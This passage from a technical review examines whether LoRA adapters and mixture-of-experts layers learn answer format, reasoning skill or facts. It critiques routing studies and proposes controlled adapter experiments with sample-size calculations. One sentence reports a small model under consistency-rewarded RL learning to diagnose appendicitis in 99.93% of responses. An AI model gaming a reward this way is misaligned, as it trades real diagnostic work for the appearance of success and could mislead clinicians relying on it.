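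The flashcards also don't seem to need arithmetic. Han and colleagues print eight of them, on subjects such as the muscle that lifts the arm and the usual cause of pneumonia, and none requires a calculation. Numerical reasoning is therefore unlikely to explain a lower loss on cards like these.

The search may have added mathematics because of a very small improvement. An addition has to lower the mean loss by more than 0.01, which is a total of 0.4 for a 40-token answer. Raising the probability of a single common word from 0.60 to 0.90 is enough. The published examples give only the combined drop for chat and mathematics, so the chat adapters may account for nearly all of it.

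Brainstacks did not include a random or format-only adapter among the options, so it does not show how low the loss can go without any useful skill. This omission is serious because random adapters did about as well as real ones in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

Abu Ayyash considers a rival explanation, that the chat or mathematics data contained the medical answers. The paper reports that UltraFeedback, a chat dataset, contains no medical flashcards and that GSM8K contains no clinical content. But the two domains drew on seven datasets, and the paper names only these two in its check. Checking the chat data for flashcards is also narrower than checking it for any medical content. Abu Ayyash added a keyword filter after an earlier chat dataset turned out to include medical examples. The claim that the adapters saw "zero medical data" is therefore stronger than the check supports.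 Still, leakage isn't needed to explain the result, and a few medical conversations probably wouldn't have cut the loss this much.

### The benchmarks

If the adapters held general reasoning skills, the full system should do better than the unmodified Gemma on tests of reasoning. Abu Ayyash compared the two on eight benchmarks, using 200 questions from each. The unmodified Gemma averaged 48.6% and the full system 48.0%. Of the two sets of medical exam questions, the full system did worse on MedQA (35.0% against 38.5%) and better on MedMCQA (36.0% against 33.0%). Both scored 66.5% on GSM8K, even though GSM8K was part of the mathematics adapters' training data.

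Abu Ayyash points out that with 200 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 7 points. The adapters could therefore have produced a small gain or a small loss. The scores show no gain comparable to the 50–70% reductions in flashcard loss.

The answer format would explain the contrast. Except on GSM8K, the system chose the option with the highest average log-probability per token. The options all follow the same question and tend to be worded alike, so an adapter that predicts their general wording better raises all their scores and leaves the ranking much the same. An adapter with more medical knowledge should raise the right option's score more than the others.

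Training on medical data can improve exam scores more than general instruction tuning does. Han and colleagues tested several 13-billion-parameter models on practice questions for the three steps of the US medical licensing exam. The base model, LLaMA, scored between 22% and 28%. Alpaca, the same model after general instruction tuning, scored between 30% and 32%. Their own version, fine-tuned on medical data that included the flashcards, scored between 47% and 60%.

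That is hard to explain if medical fine-tuning adds only general abilities, but it doesn't establish what was added. The training data included other exam questions, so the model was trained on the format as well as the subject. When Han and colleagues used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, the medical model scored only 25% to 26%, about the same as the base model.

### A model that had read only children's stories

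Abu Ayyash anticipated the objection that Gemma had already learned some medicine and code, and repeated the experiment on a small model pretrained only on simple children's stories. Instead of LoRA adapters, this model had six-layer networks called blocks, each with about 100 million weights and trained on medicine, code or mathematics.

This time, turning on the medical block lowered the loss on medical prompts by 2.4 to 3.8, and the code and mathematics blocks lowered it even more on their own subjects. In single-domain tests, the router learned to pick the matching domain every time. There was no chat block, so the search had no general-purpose option. The medical prompts went to the medical block, the opposite of what happened with Gemma, yet the paper presents the experiment as independent confirmation of the Gemma result.

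Abu Ayyash relies mainly on the model's output. When asked for a Python function to reverse a string, with the code block on, the model wrote "def", a made-up name, an opening bracket and then phrases like "soft buildings sing loudly". The paper describes this as a capability for "code-like formatting" that doesn't depend on knowing Python. The output does have the format of a program, but it can't reverse a string, so it is no evidence of procedural logic, the primitive that the paper attributes to code training.

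In one respect, the output counts against the paper's conclusion. The code block must have stored the small fact that Python functions start with "def", because children's stories don't contain it.

### What the routing result does support

The chat and mathematics adapters made medical flashcards much easier to predict, apparently with little or no medical training data, so what they learned was useful outside their own domains. If a developer wants to lower token loss, the subject of a prompt can therefore be a poor guide to which adapter to load, and it is sensible to measure the loss directly instead.

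The result also fits the pretraining view. Abu Ayyash writes that the adapters help Gemma use knowledge it already contains and don't add new facts. Abu Ayyash also trained similar adapters on a model with random initial weights, got poor results, and concluded that the knowledge has to be in the base model first. But if Gemma already contained most of the facts on the flashcards, even a medical adapter that stored many facts would have added little. The same test could easily turn out differently with facts that weren't in Gemma's training data, since adapters can store new facts, as Tan and colleagues showed with random codes.

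Brainstacks says in its abstract that adapters encode cognitive primitives "rather than domain-specific knowledge", but its closing section says "not only domain-specific knowledge". The weaker claim in the closing section is plausible, though the crossed experiments by Goudarzi and colleagues are better evidence that methods carry over between topics. The stronger claim in the abstract would require showing that the medical adapters contain no medical knowledge, which the search never tested.

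Abu Ayyash argues that if adapters hold general abilities rather than domain knowledge, five of them give 31 combinations, enough to cover many domains without training an adapter for each. But no combination of chat and mathematics adapters will contain information about the side effects of a drug approved after Gemma's training ended. In the paper's own example of how to use the system, a hospital loads the medical adapters.

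## Can routing patterns show what an expert or adapter has learned?

A routing pattern alone shows which parts of a model process an input, but not what those parts contribute. To find that out, researchers have to remove or replace the parts and see what changes. These tests have often given little support to subject labels such as "mathematics expert", except in models whose developers trained the experts to specialise.

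### From "used for" to "knows"

The same routing record can be consistent with different explanations of what an expert does. If a router always sends the word "acetylcholine" to expert 12, that expert might store what acetylcholine does, it might only help to spell long chemical words, or it might add almost nothing because the other active experts do the same job.

The spelling explanation is plausible. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes an expert in an early layer of OLMoE, a small open mixture-of-experts model. This expert responds to "amine" in "glutamine" and makes other fragments of chemical words more likely.

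In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested whether the experts a model uses are the ones it needs. They studied three models and four statistics that engineers use to decide which experts to delete, such as how often the router picks an expert. At 200 positions in a text, they removed the active expert that a statistic ranked highest, then the one it ranked lowest, and compared the effects on the loss for the next token. Across 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model, no statistic reliably predicted which removal would do more damage. With 200 positions each, the tests could have missed small effects.

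Redundancy explains much of this. OLMoE uses eight experts for each token. In the early and middle layers that Engmann and colleagues tested, removing seven of the eight raised the loss by less than 0.083 on average, but in the last layer, removing two raised it by 0.155. So an expert can be used constantly and still be replaceable, although an average over ordinary Wikipedia text could hide the fact that the model no longer knows something rare.

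### Do experts divide up the subjects?

Early evidence didn't support the common explanation that experts in a mixture-of-experts model divide the work by subject. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) recounts that the developers of Mixtral, which has eight experts per layer, reported in 2024 no obvious link between a text's topic and the experts that processed it. But Mixtral may be unusual. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) think the likely cause of its result is "upcycling", a training method in which all the experts start as copies of one network.

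Load balancing also affects whether experts specialise. Developers usually add a penalty that makes the router use all the experts about equally. If the penalty applies within a single text, the router has to spread even an article written entirely in Arabic over every expert. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts. When they balanced the load over many texts, experts could specialise by language and still get similar amounts of work. Specialisation therefore depends partly on the developer's choices, and a result from one model may not hold for another.

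### The "Standing Committee"

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that a few experts receive most of the routing weight whatever the subject. They ran three models on MMLU, grouped its 57 subjects into nine domains, and averaged the routing weight each expert received in each domain. The same small group, which they call a Standing Committee, received the most weight in nearly every domain. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 routed experts received 70.5% of the weight.

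By default, the routing was recorded only at the last token of each question. If all the prompts ended with the same word, such as "Answer:", the last token would be the same for law and biology questions, so similar routing would be unsurprising.

They conclude that the committee handles reasoning structure and grammar, while peripheral experts hold domain knowledge, but the evidence for this is thin. It comes from a chart of the words that repeatedly activate each committee member, which includes words such as "Which", "Suppose" and "the" but no technical terms. A word qualified for the chart only if it activated the expert in at least three domains, and a term like "acetylcholine" rarely comes up outside biology and medicine. A committee member could therefore hold a lot of pharmacology knowledge and still look like a grammar expert on this chart.

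The researchers also removed the committee from one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time and retested the model on MMLU.

| Layer without its committee | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 58 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 52 | 36 |
| 10 | 9 | 55 | 36 |
| 26 | 3 | 59 | 38 |

The model clearly works badly without these experts, but the table doesn't show that they do the reasoning. A model that could no longer reason but still picked a letter should get about 25% of answers right. This one got between 5% and 19%, which suggests much of its output was garbled. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare this with removing random experts. Removing any experts that carry so much of a layer's weight might have done similar damage.

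### What the router responds to

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick explain routing with simple algebra. A router multiplies a token's internal state h by a matrix P, which has one row for each expert, and picks the experts with the highest scores. For any two tokens,

‖P h₁ − P h₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ × ‖h₁ − h₂‖

where ‖P‖ is the most that P can stretch a vector. Tokens with similar internal states must therefore get similar scores. (The paper proves a tighter version of this bound.) The reverse isn't true, because P turns thousands of numbers into a few dozen scores, and very different states can end up with the same experts. Routing reflects whatever makes internal states similar, which could be the subject but could also be the language or the style.

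Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested how much style affects routing by running 60 language models' solutions to 30 competition problems through three mixture-of-experts models. Solutions to the same problem from different language models shared about 60% of their most-used experts, and solutions to different problems from the same language model shared about as many. Writing style seems to affect routing about as much as the mathematics does.

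They also found that routing can change when a model moves from processing a prompt to generating an answer. The late layers of gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts to process a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon, but the routing diverged as the model generated an answer to the question. When the researchers kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, the loss on prompts rose by less than 10%, but the loss on text that included an answer rose far more. A study that records routing only on questions, as the committee study did, can miss experts that matter for the answers.

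### One narrow job or many?

Lasy and colleagues argue that each expert handles many small, unrelated topics. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into narrow features. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and assigned each feature to one of about 50 topics. An expert's features covered 11.3 topics on average in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE. Features chosen at random would cover about 16.6. One expert responded to both "medical conditions" and "electronic components".

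Lasy and colleagues' standard for a subject specialist, that it cover a single topic, is too strict, since medicine alone could take up several of the 50 topics. They also assigned each feature to only one expert, so two experts that shared a subject had to split its features, which may have made both look more scattered. Still, an average of 11 topics per expert is hard to reconcile with each expert specializing in one subject.

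Herbst and colleagues conclude instead that most experts perform one narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. They had a language model describe each expert from the 20 passages where the expert's output was largest. A second model then used the description to pick out passages that activated the expert. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, which combines precision and recall.

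Lasy and colleagues point out that half of the test passages were positive, so a model that always answered yes would score 0.67. In their own test, where only 15% were positive, the same model would score 0.26.

| Source of the descriptions | F1, gpt-oss-20b | F1, OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Passages with the largest output (Herbst and colleagues' method) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.49 | 0.60 |

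Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of passages. An expert may look specialized on the passages where its output is largest and much less specialized on others.

The features predict when the router will choose an expert, but neither study shows what the expert then contributes. Herbst and colleagues describe one of their tests as causal, but it only estimated how strongly an expert's output favoured a target word, without removing the expert. In most cases the expert was among the top eight contributors in its layer, but OLMoE uses eight experts per token, so nearly any expert the router picked would qualify.

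### Removing groups of experts

Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, ran a more careful test on Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters and 128 routed experts per layer. Before removing anything, they chose six groups of 16 experts, each favoured by the router for a particular kind of text. A group counted as a module only if removing it raised the loss in its own domain by clearly more than removing 16 random experts did. The loss in any related domain also couldn't rise by more than a third as much as in the group's own domain.

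| Group | Loss increase in its own domain | Level to beat, from random removals | Largest increase in a related domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) |
| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | – |

Only the Arabic group met both conditions after accounting for sampling error. Spanish and mathematics also met them on the raw figures, and code narrowly missed.

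The apparent importance of an expert group also depended on the measure. Removing the mathematics group lowered accuracy by 16 points on a 25-question mathematics test (four answers) and by 11 points on MMLU-Pro, which suggests that other subjects rely on the same experts. Removing the code group raised the loss on the text of programming problems by 1.29, but the model still solved as many of 60 problems as before. A test that small could have missed a small effect. Still, experts can evidently matter a lot for predicting text about code and much less for writing code that works. The adapter search in *Brainstacks* used only token loss, so it couldn't have detected such a difference.

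Salomone and colleagues also removed up to 32 of the most widely shared experts, and accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by only about 11 points. This seems to contradict the committee study, in which removing a few experts from one layer severely impaired the model. The two models may differ, or the results may conflict because Salomone and colleagues appear to have used one list of expert numbers for every layer. Expert 30 in one layer has no connection to expert 30 in the next, and committees have different members in each layer, so a single list would miss many of them. It would also make the six groups look less specialised than the experts really are.

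The choice of layer matters in other models too. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports that removing the experts used for only one language clearly lowered accuracy in that language in early or late layers, but made almost no difference in the middle layers. This fits the evidence that models use much of the same machinery to reason in different languages. It also shows that routing can be just as language-specific in layers where removing the experts hardly affects accuracy.

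Removing a single expert can change a model's predictions. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), removing one expert lowered the probability that "brain" would follow the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%. The expert influences the wording of medical text, but this doesn't show that it stores medical facts, because "brain" isn't the answer to a medical question.

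### Experts trained to specialise

Routing can be a good guide to what experts have learned when developers train them for particular roles. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) gave small Llama models four experts per layer, one each for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. They trained the experts on a small set of examples sorted by type, then the router on the same examples, and finally the whole model on ordinary instruction data.

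The router then sent arithmetic mainly to the logic expert. According to the project page for *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, removing that expert sharply lowered scores on two mathematics tests, while removing the social expert slightly raised them, so the effect depended on which expert was removed. The separation was less clear elsewhere. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that removing the language expert hurt performance on everything, and that some groups of questions in broader tests relied on several experts.

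This is good evidence that a model can have specialised parts, and that they can survive further training on mixed data. We can infer little from it about experts that nobody trained to specialise. The logic expert may have learned the notation and layout of mathematics along with the reasoning.

### What do borrowed adapters contribute?

Adapters pose the same problem, because a method that gives an adapter a large weight on a task may seem to have found relevant knowledge in it. Liu and colleagues tested this with their 958 public adapters for Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 62 tasks they had 100 examples, 80 for training and 20 for validation. Their merging method replaced each weight matrix W with

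W + Σ αᵢ sᵢ BᵢAᵢ, summed over the chosen adapters

Each sᵢBᵢAᵢ is the standard LoRA update from one adapter. The method freezes the adapters and learns only the mixing weights αᵢ, with a separate set for each matrix. The table shows average accuracy over the 62 tasks.

| Adapters used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.467 |
| 30 random public adapters, plain average | 0.496 |
| 30 best public adapters, learned mix | 0.652 |
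| New adapter trained on the 100 examples | 0.657 |
| New adapter and 30 public ones, learned mix | 0.675 |
| New adapter and 30 filled with random numbers, learned mix | 0.672 |

The rise from 0.467 to 0.652 with public adapters alone may not all be transfer, because learning the mix is itself training on the task. Mixing 30 adapters can involve up to 6,720 weights, since each adapter can change seven matrices in each of Llama's 32 layers. The public adapters did contain something useful, since choosing them by their score on the task worked better than choosing them at random. That advantage nearly disappeared once the pool included the new adapter.

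The random adapters are the most informative control. Liu and colleagues filled them with random numbers that had the same spread as those in the public adapters, so they contained no knowledge of any task. They still produced 0.015 of the 0.018 gain over the new adapter alone, so at most a sixth of the gain can depend on what the public adapters had learned.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the rest is regularisation, meaning anything that stops a model from fitting the quirks of a small training set. An adapter trained on 80 examples has probably learned some of these quirks. Learning the mix rescales that adapter in each layer and adds other fixed patterns to it, which could weaken the effect of the quirks. Rescaling might be enough even without other adapters.

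The random control rules out knowledge as the main cause, but it doesn't prove that regularisation is the cause instead. Liu and colleagues also tried standard forms of regularisation while training the new adapter, such as randomly switching off parts of the adapter or penalising large weights, and the best of these reached only 0.659. They think merging may also work a little like averaging the answers of several models.

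The mixing weights were a poor indicator of how useful each adapter was. Among public adapters, the one that scored best on a task got about the same weight as the others, and weaker adapters sometimes got more.

Liu and colleagues found transfer when they replaced the public adapters with ones they had trained on the other tasks in their collection, which did better than random adapters. They then left out the 5, 10, 15 or 20 adapters that scored best on the target task, and the benefit shrank until the rest did no better than random ones. Useful transfer came only from adapters trained on closely related tasks, which probably share the target task's answer format as well as its content.

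The public adapters may still have learned something. Liu and colleagues say that a better selection method might find useful ones, or that adapters trained with different data and settings may not combine well with a new adapter.

### Learned routing against averaging

An earlier paper, *Multi-Head Adapter Routing for Cross-Task Generalization* (Caccia et al., 2023), raised similar doubts about routers. It examined a method in which many tasks share a small set of adapters and a router learns which mix each task should use. One explanation for the method's success was that each adapter holds a reusable part of a skill, and the router recombines these parts for a new task.

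To test this, they trained the adapters with routing, then discarded the router, averaged all the adapters into one, and fine-tuned it on a few examples of a new task. The table shows a T5 model's accuracy on new tasks.

| Training on many tasks | Adapting to a new task | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One shared adapter | Fine-tune it | 66.0 |
| Several adapters, random routing | Average, then fine-tune | about 66 |
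| Several adapters, learned routing | Fine-tune adapters and routing | 69.1 |
| Several adapters, learned routing | Average, then fine-tune | 69.1 |
| Several adapters, learned routing | Tune the routing only | 68.3 |

Learned routing helped during the first stage, apparently by keeping the tasks from interfering with each other, but adapting to a new task worked equally well without it. The mix of adapters that a router chooses for a new task is therefore weak evidence that those adapters hold the skills the task needs.

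But averaging worked only as a starting point for further training. In a separate test without that training, the averaged adapters scored 48.0%, compared with 56.5% for the single shared adapter. The last row of the table also supports the idea of reusable parts, because tuning only the routing, with the adapters unchanged, still beat the single adapter. This result calls for caution, though, because Liu and colleagues found that learning a mix can help even when the adapters contain random numbers.

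### What each control rules out

Suppose a router picks a certain adapter for medical questions, and the model answers them well. Each test below can rule out one explanation other than the adapter having learned medicine.

| Test | Result | Explanation ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the adapter | Medical scores fall | The adapter does nothing, or the others can replace it |
| Remove random parts of the same size | Scores fall much less | Any damage of that size would have the same effect |
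| Remove the adapter and test other subjects | Other scores hold up | The adapter helps equally with everything |
| Swap in an adapter trained on another subject | Medical scores fall | Any trained adapter would do |
| Swap in random numbers and learn the mix again | Medical scores fall | The gain comes from regularisation or extra adjustable weights |

If removing the adapter changes nothing, the result is harder to interpret, because the adapter may still contain medical facts that the model also stores elsewhere.

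An adapter could also pass all five tests without containing any medical knowledge. If the medical test required an unusual answer format and only this adapter had learned it, removing or swapping the adapter would lower the medical scores without changing the others.

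## Which experiments would separate format, skill and fact?

Comparing a set of matched adapters can come close to separating format, skill and fact, which no single comparison can do. Each adapter is trained on data that keeps some of what a model could learn from medical answers and removes the rest. Readers can also use these comparisons as a checklist, because if a paper skips one, the corresponding explanation usually can't be ruled out.

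### Six adapters and four tests

Suppose a researcher wants to know why training on medical answers improves a model. Every answer has the same template, a short explanation followed by "Answer:" and a letter, and reaches its conclusion by ruling out alternatives. The researcher trains five LoRA adapters and fills a sixth with random numbers:

- **True answers:** medical questions with their correct answers.
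- **Shuffled answers:** the same questions and answers, with each answer moved to a different question.
- **Plain text:** the same medical facts in short passages, with no questions.
- **Law:** questions about contract law, answered in the same template by quoting the rule that applies.
- **Engine repair:** questions about engine faults, answered in the same template by ruling out alternatives.
- **Random numbers:** no training. A new LoRA adapter normally starts with one matrix at zero and so changes nothing. Random numbers with the same spread as trained weights also show whether a disturbance of that size affects the scores.

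The adapters should have the same rank, cover the same layers (including the feed-forward layers, where adapters store facts best) and train for the same number of steps. They should also train on the same number of tokens that count towards the loss, because SFT usually computes the loss only on the answers, while training on plain text uses every token. Each medical fact should also appear equally often in the question-and-answer data and in the plain text.

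Shuffling removes a fact only if the answer doesn't restate the question. If an answer reads "Atropine treats organophosphate poisoning", the model can learn that fact whichever question comes before it. The answers therefore shouldn't name the condition they are about.

The recall test repeats questions from the medical training data, while the other three tests use new patient cases or questions with four options. The reworded test asks for the same facts as the recall test in different words. The inference test uses patient cases that require two facts that never appear together in training. The new-domain test asks about faults in heating systems and supplies all the necessary facts, so a model can solve it by ruling out alternatives.

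The table shows which tests each adapter should improve if format, skill, fact or elicitation were the whole explanation.

| Adapter | Format | Skill | Fact | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | All four | Inference, new domain | Recall, reworded, perhaps inference | All four |
| Shuffled answers | All four | None | None | Perhaps all four |
| Plain text | None | None | Recall, reworded, perhaps inference | Recall, reworded |
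| Law | All four | None | None | All four |
| Engine repair | All four | Inference, new domain | None | All four |
| Random numbers | None | None | None | None |

The adapters alone can't distinguish elicitation from learning a format or learning facts. The format and elicitation explanations predict nearly the same pattern, because almost any sensible training could draw out an ability the model already has. The fact and elicitation explanations both predict a gain from plain text, because training on a fact the model already knows can make it easier to recall.

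### An example with invented scores

Real results would probably be a mixture. These scores are invented, in percent correct.

| Adapter | Recall | Reworded | Inference | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 40 | 40 | 30 | 35 |
| Law | 48 | 48 | 36 | 42 |
| Shuffled answers | 47 | 47 | 35 | 41 |
| Engine repair | 48 | 49 | 44 | 54 |
| Plain text | 58 | 57 | 33 | 35 |
| True answers | 75 | 66 | 47 | 52 |

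Law training adds 6 to 8 points on every test. The law data contains no medicine and no ruling out of alternatives, so these points must come from format or elicitation. Training on shuffled answers works about as well as law training, which suggests that shuffling removed the medical content without teaching the model many wrong patterns. If the shuffled adapter had scored well below the random one, comparing it with the adapter trained on true answers would exaggerate what the true answers taught.

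The engine-repair and law data both use the template and neither contains medicine, so the difference between their results isolates the method. That difference is 0 and 1 points on the two recall tests, 8 points on inference and 12 points in the new domain, so the method helps only where the model has something to work out. However, the engine data might also be better written. Pairing each domain with each method, as Goudarzi and colleagues did, would cancel out differences in writing quality between domains, but not the effect of a layout that always accompanies the method.

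The best test of factual learning compares training on true answers with training on shuffled ones. The difference is 28 points on recall but 19 on reworded questions, so about a third of the recall gain depends on the exact wording. The plain-text adapter gains 17 points on reworded questions without training on any questions, which is further evidence of factual learning.

The inference scores are ambiguous. The adapter trained on true answers scored only 3 points higher than the one trained on engine repair. This could mean that facts contribute little, or that a patient case requires both a fact and a method, so neither helps much alone. An extra adapter trained on a mixture of plain text and engine repair would test the second explanation. If it scored far above 44, the model would have combined facts from the plain text with a method from engine repair.

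### Facts that pretraining cannot contain

The 17 points gained from plain text could reflect new medical knowledge or better access to what the model already knew. Testing with invented facts removes this ambiguity because the model can't have learned them before. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives in a real hierarchy of animals and objects with nonsense words, so dogs became "gruds" and mammals became "abmes". On their simpler nonsense datasets, the model scored near chance before fine-tuning, as expected if the facts were new to it.

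Each wrong option was true of something else in the dataset, so a model couldn't find the answer by picking the only familiar word. In a medical version, the wrong options should be invented drugs that treat other invented diseases.

Another useful check from this study is to put the facts in the prompt. With a whole dataset of facts about fictional celebrities in its prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash named celebrities from their descriptions almost perfectly. After fine-tuning on sentences that gave the name first, it scored near zero. The model could evidently make the inference, so its failure after fine-tuning came from how it had learned the facts. If a model also fails with the facts in its prompt, it may lack the skill.

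Lampinen and colleagues improved the fine-tuned model by adding inferences to its training data. A researcher running the six-adapter study should instead keep every conclusion in the inference test out of the training data, because otherwise the test measures recall.

*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) presents invented events both as web-style documents and as question-answer pairs, which is almost the data needed for the plain-text comparison. Researchers can also use a language model to write questions from a list of facts, then check a sample by hand, as Dai and colleagues did.

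### A base model with a good prompt

Suppose the unmodified model scores 48 on recall when its prompt contains three worked examples. Then the 8-point gain from law training can be achieved without any training. This control takes little compute and can change a study's conclusion.

In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) compared general language models with medical versions, which developers had trained further, mostly on medical text. They searched up to 110 combinations of prompt layout and worked examples separately for each model. On tests of medical knowledge with three examples in the prompt, the medical model was significantly better in 12.4% of comparisons, significantly worse in 38.2%, and tied in the rest.

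Many of the losses were probably format failures rather than damage from medical training. When the researchers restricted the models to answering with an option letter, the medical models lost only 14.6% of comparisons and won 11.2%. The study is good evidence that many reported gains depend on the prompt. It is weaker evidence that medical text teaches no facts, because the general models' pretraining data may have included the same articles.

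### The same practice for every model

A prompt may not be enough to teach a model an unfamiliar kind of test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) propose fine-tuning every model on the same practice data before comparing them. They tested 56 base models. For the same amount of pretraining computation, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. After this fine-tuning, the differences were small and no longer statistically significant.

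The mathematics practice consisted of about 600,000 problems with solutions. That is enough to teach some mathematics as well as the format, so it could have hidden a real difference in skill by teaching the older models mathematics they lacked.

Their multiple-choice results are more convincing. Older and newer models did about equally well on two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, when the researchers scored the probability of each answer's text. The newer models were clearly ahead when the same questions listed lettered options, but training on other multiple-choice questions removed that lead. The lead came from familiarity with the format, since the content of the questions was the same in both versions.

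In the six-adapter study, the practice questions should use the template but have answers the model already knows. Practice might raise recall from 40 to 48 for the random-number adapter and from 58 to 66 for the plain-text adapter, and leave it at 75 for the true-answer adapter. The 18-point gap between the plain-text and random-number adapters would then be very unlikely to come from format.

In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) gave one small model 1,000 practice examples from each of four sources, and its MATH500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. They propose RL instead, in which the model practises first on one question with a known answer, then on the test questions themselves, with a reward for agreeing with the majority of its own answers.

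With this practice, an average gap of 27 points between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its fine-tuned versions almost disappeared. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task. But their practice is itself RL on mathematics, which may draw out better reasoning as well as a better format, so the result supports elicitation in general more than format specifically. Models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions kept an advantage, which fits other evidence that SFT on a stronger model's solutions adds more than RL does.

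The method also raised Gemma-3-1B's score from 21.9% to 42.3% on diagnosing patients from their records. Without the one labelled example, however, another small model learned to give consistent answers by diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses.

### Testing without the scaffold

Worked answers often follow a fixed series of labelled steps. If a model improves only when the prompt asks for those steps, it may have learned only the format. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (COCOT)*, using questions about social situations in images. They fine-tuned two models on reasoning with three labelled stages, "Perception", "Situation" and "Norm", and then tested them with an ordinary prompt that mentioned none of these.

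Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 38.5% to 43.1% on a test of what speakers mean and from 56.5% to 58.8% on a test of social common sense. Park and colleagues conclude that the models learned the reasoning structure, not just how to format their answers.

The test shows that the gain doesn't depend on the prompt, but not that the stages caused it, because the reported results include no model trained on the same questions with ordinary solutions. Such a model might have improved just as much from practice on the task. A model can also write the three stages without being asked, so researchers should count how often it does. They could also train another adapter on the same reasoning with the labels removed, to find out whether the labels matter.

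### How many questions?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions a comparison needs:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × V / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and V is the variance of the difference between two models' scores on one question. z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% risk of a false alarm, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ (80% power).

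At 40% accuracy, the variance of one model's score on a question is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. If the two models answer independent sets of questions, the variances add up to 0.48. Detecting a difference of 3 points then takes

n = 2.80² × 0.48 / 0.03² ≈ 4,200 questions per adapter

Testing both models on the same questions reduces this number, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that V is usually close to the variance for a single model, here 0.24. That halves the number of questions needed to about 2,100, and the same questions can test all six adapters.

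Sampling several answers to each question also reduces noise, since part of it comes from randomness in the model's answers. On a programming test with 164 problems, Wang estimates that the smallest detectable difference between two models is 11 points if each answers a different set of questions once. It falls to 2 to 4 points if both answer the same questions and their scores are averaged over several answers.

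Park and colleagues' test of speakers' meaning had 253 questions. By Wang's rule, a test of that size has a margin of error of about 6 points near 40% accuracy, so the 4.6-point gain could be chance. The starting and final scores may also come from different questions. The starting score of 38.52% matches the one they report for the full set of 1,677 questions, and no whole number of correct answers out of 253 gives that percentage.

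A test that asks about 525 facts in four ways each has 2,100 questions, but it may provide little more information than 525 questions would, because answers to rewordings of the same question are related. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error on one reading test three times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases.

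Comparing every pair of six adapters on four tests gives 60 comparisons, of which about three would look significant by chance alone. The researcher should choose the important ones in advance, such as engine repair against law in the new domain.

Many cells in the prediction table are marked "None", but a non-significant result isn't enough to show that there is no difference. The researcher has to decide beforehand how small a difference counts as none, then show that the plausible range for the difference lies within that limit. With a limit of 3 points either way, this takes about 2,300 shared questions. *A Calibrated Instrument* also compares two samples from the same model, which should show whether the test finds differences where there are none.

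### Seeds and checkpoints

Testing two adapters on more questions measures their scores more precisely, but it can't show whether another adapter trained on the same data would score the same. To find that out, the researcher has to repeat the training with different seeds.

Miller's formula also applies to training runs. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, V is 2 × 2² = 8, and detecting a 3-point difference takes about seven runs per dataset. The scores from Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three seeds had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, which would raise the requirement to about 34 runs. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but a 3-point difference between single runs is clearly weak evidence. The random adapter also needs several versions.

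The researcher should also test several checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, because scores can dip and recover and the adapters may learn at different speeds. If law training teaches the template in 50 steps and plain text takes 1,000 steps to teach the facts, a comparison at step 100 would favour the format explanation. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that models learn to recall a fact and to recognise it at different points in training. Multiple-choice questions mainly test recognition, so the recall test should also include questions without answer options.

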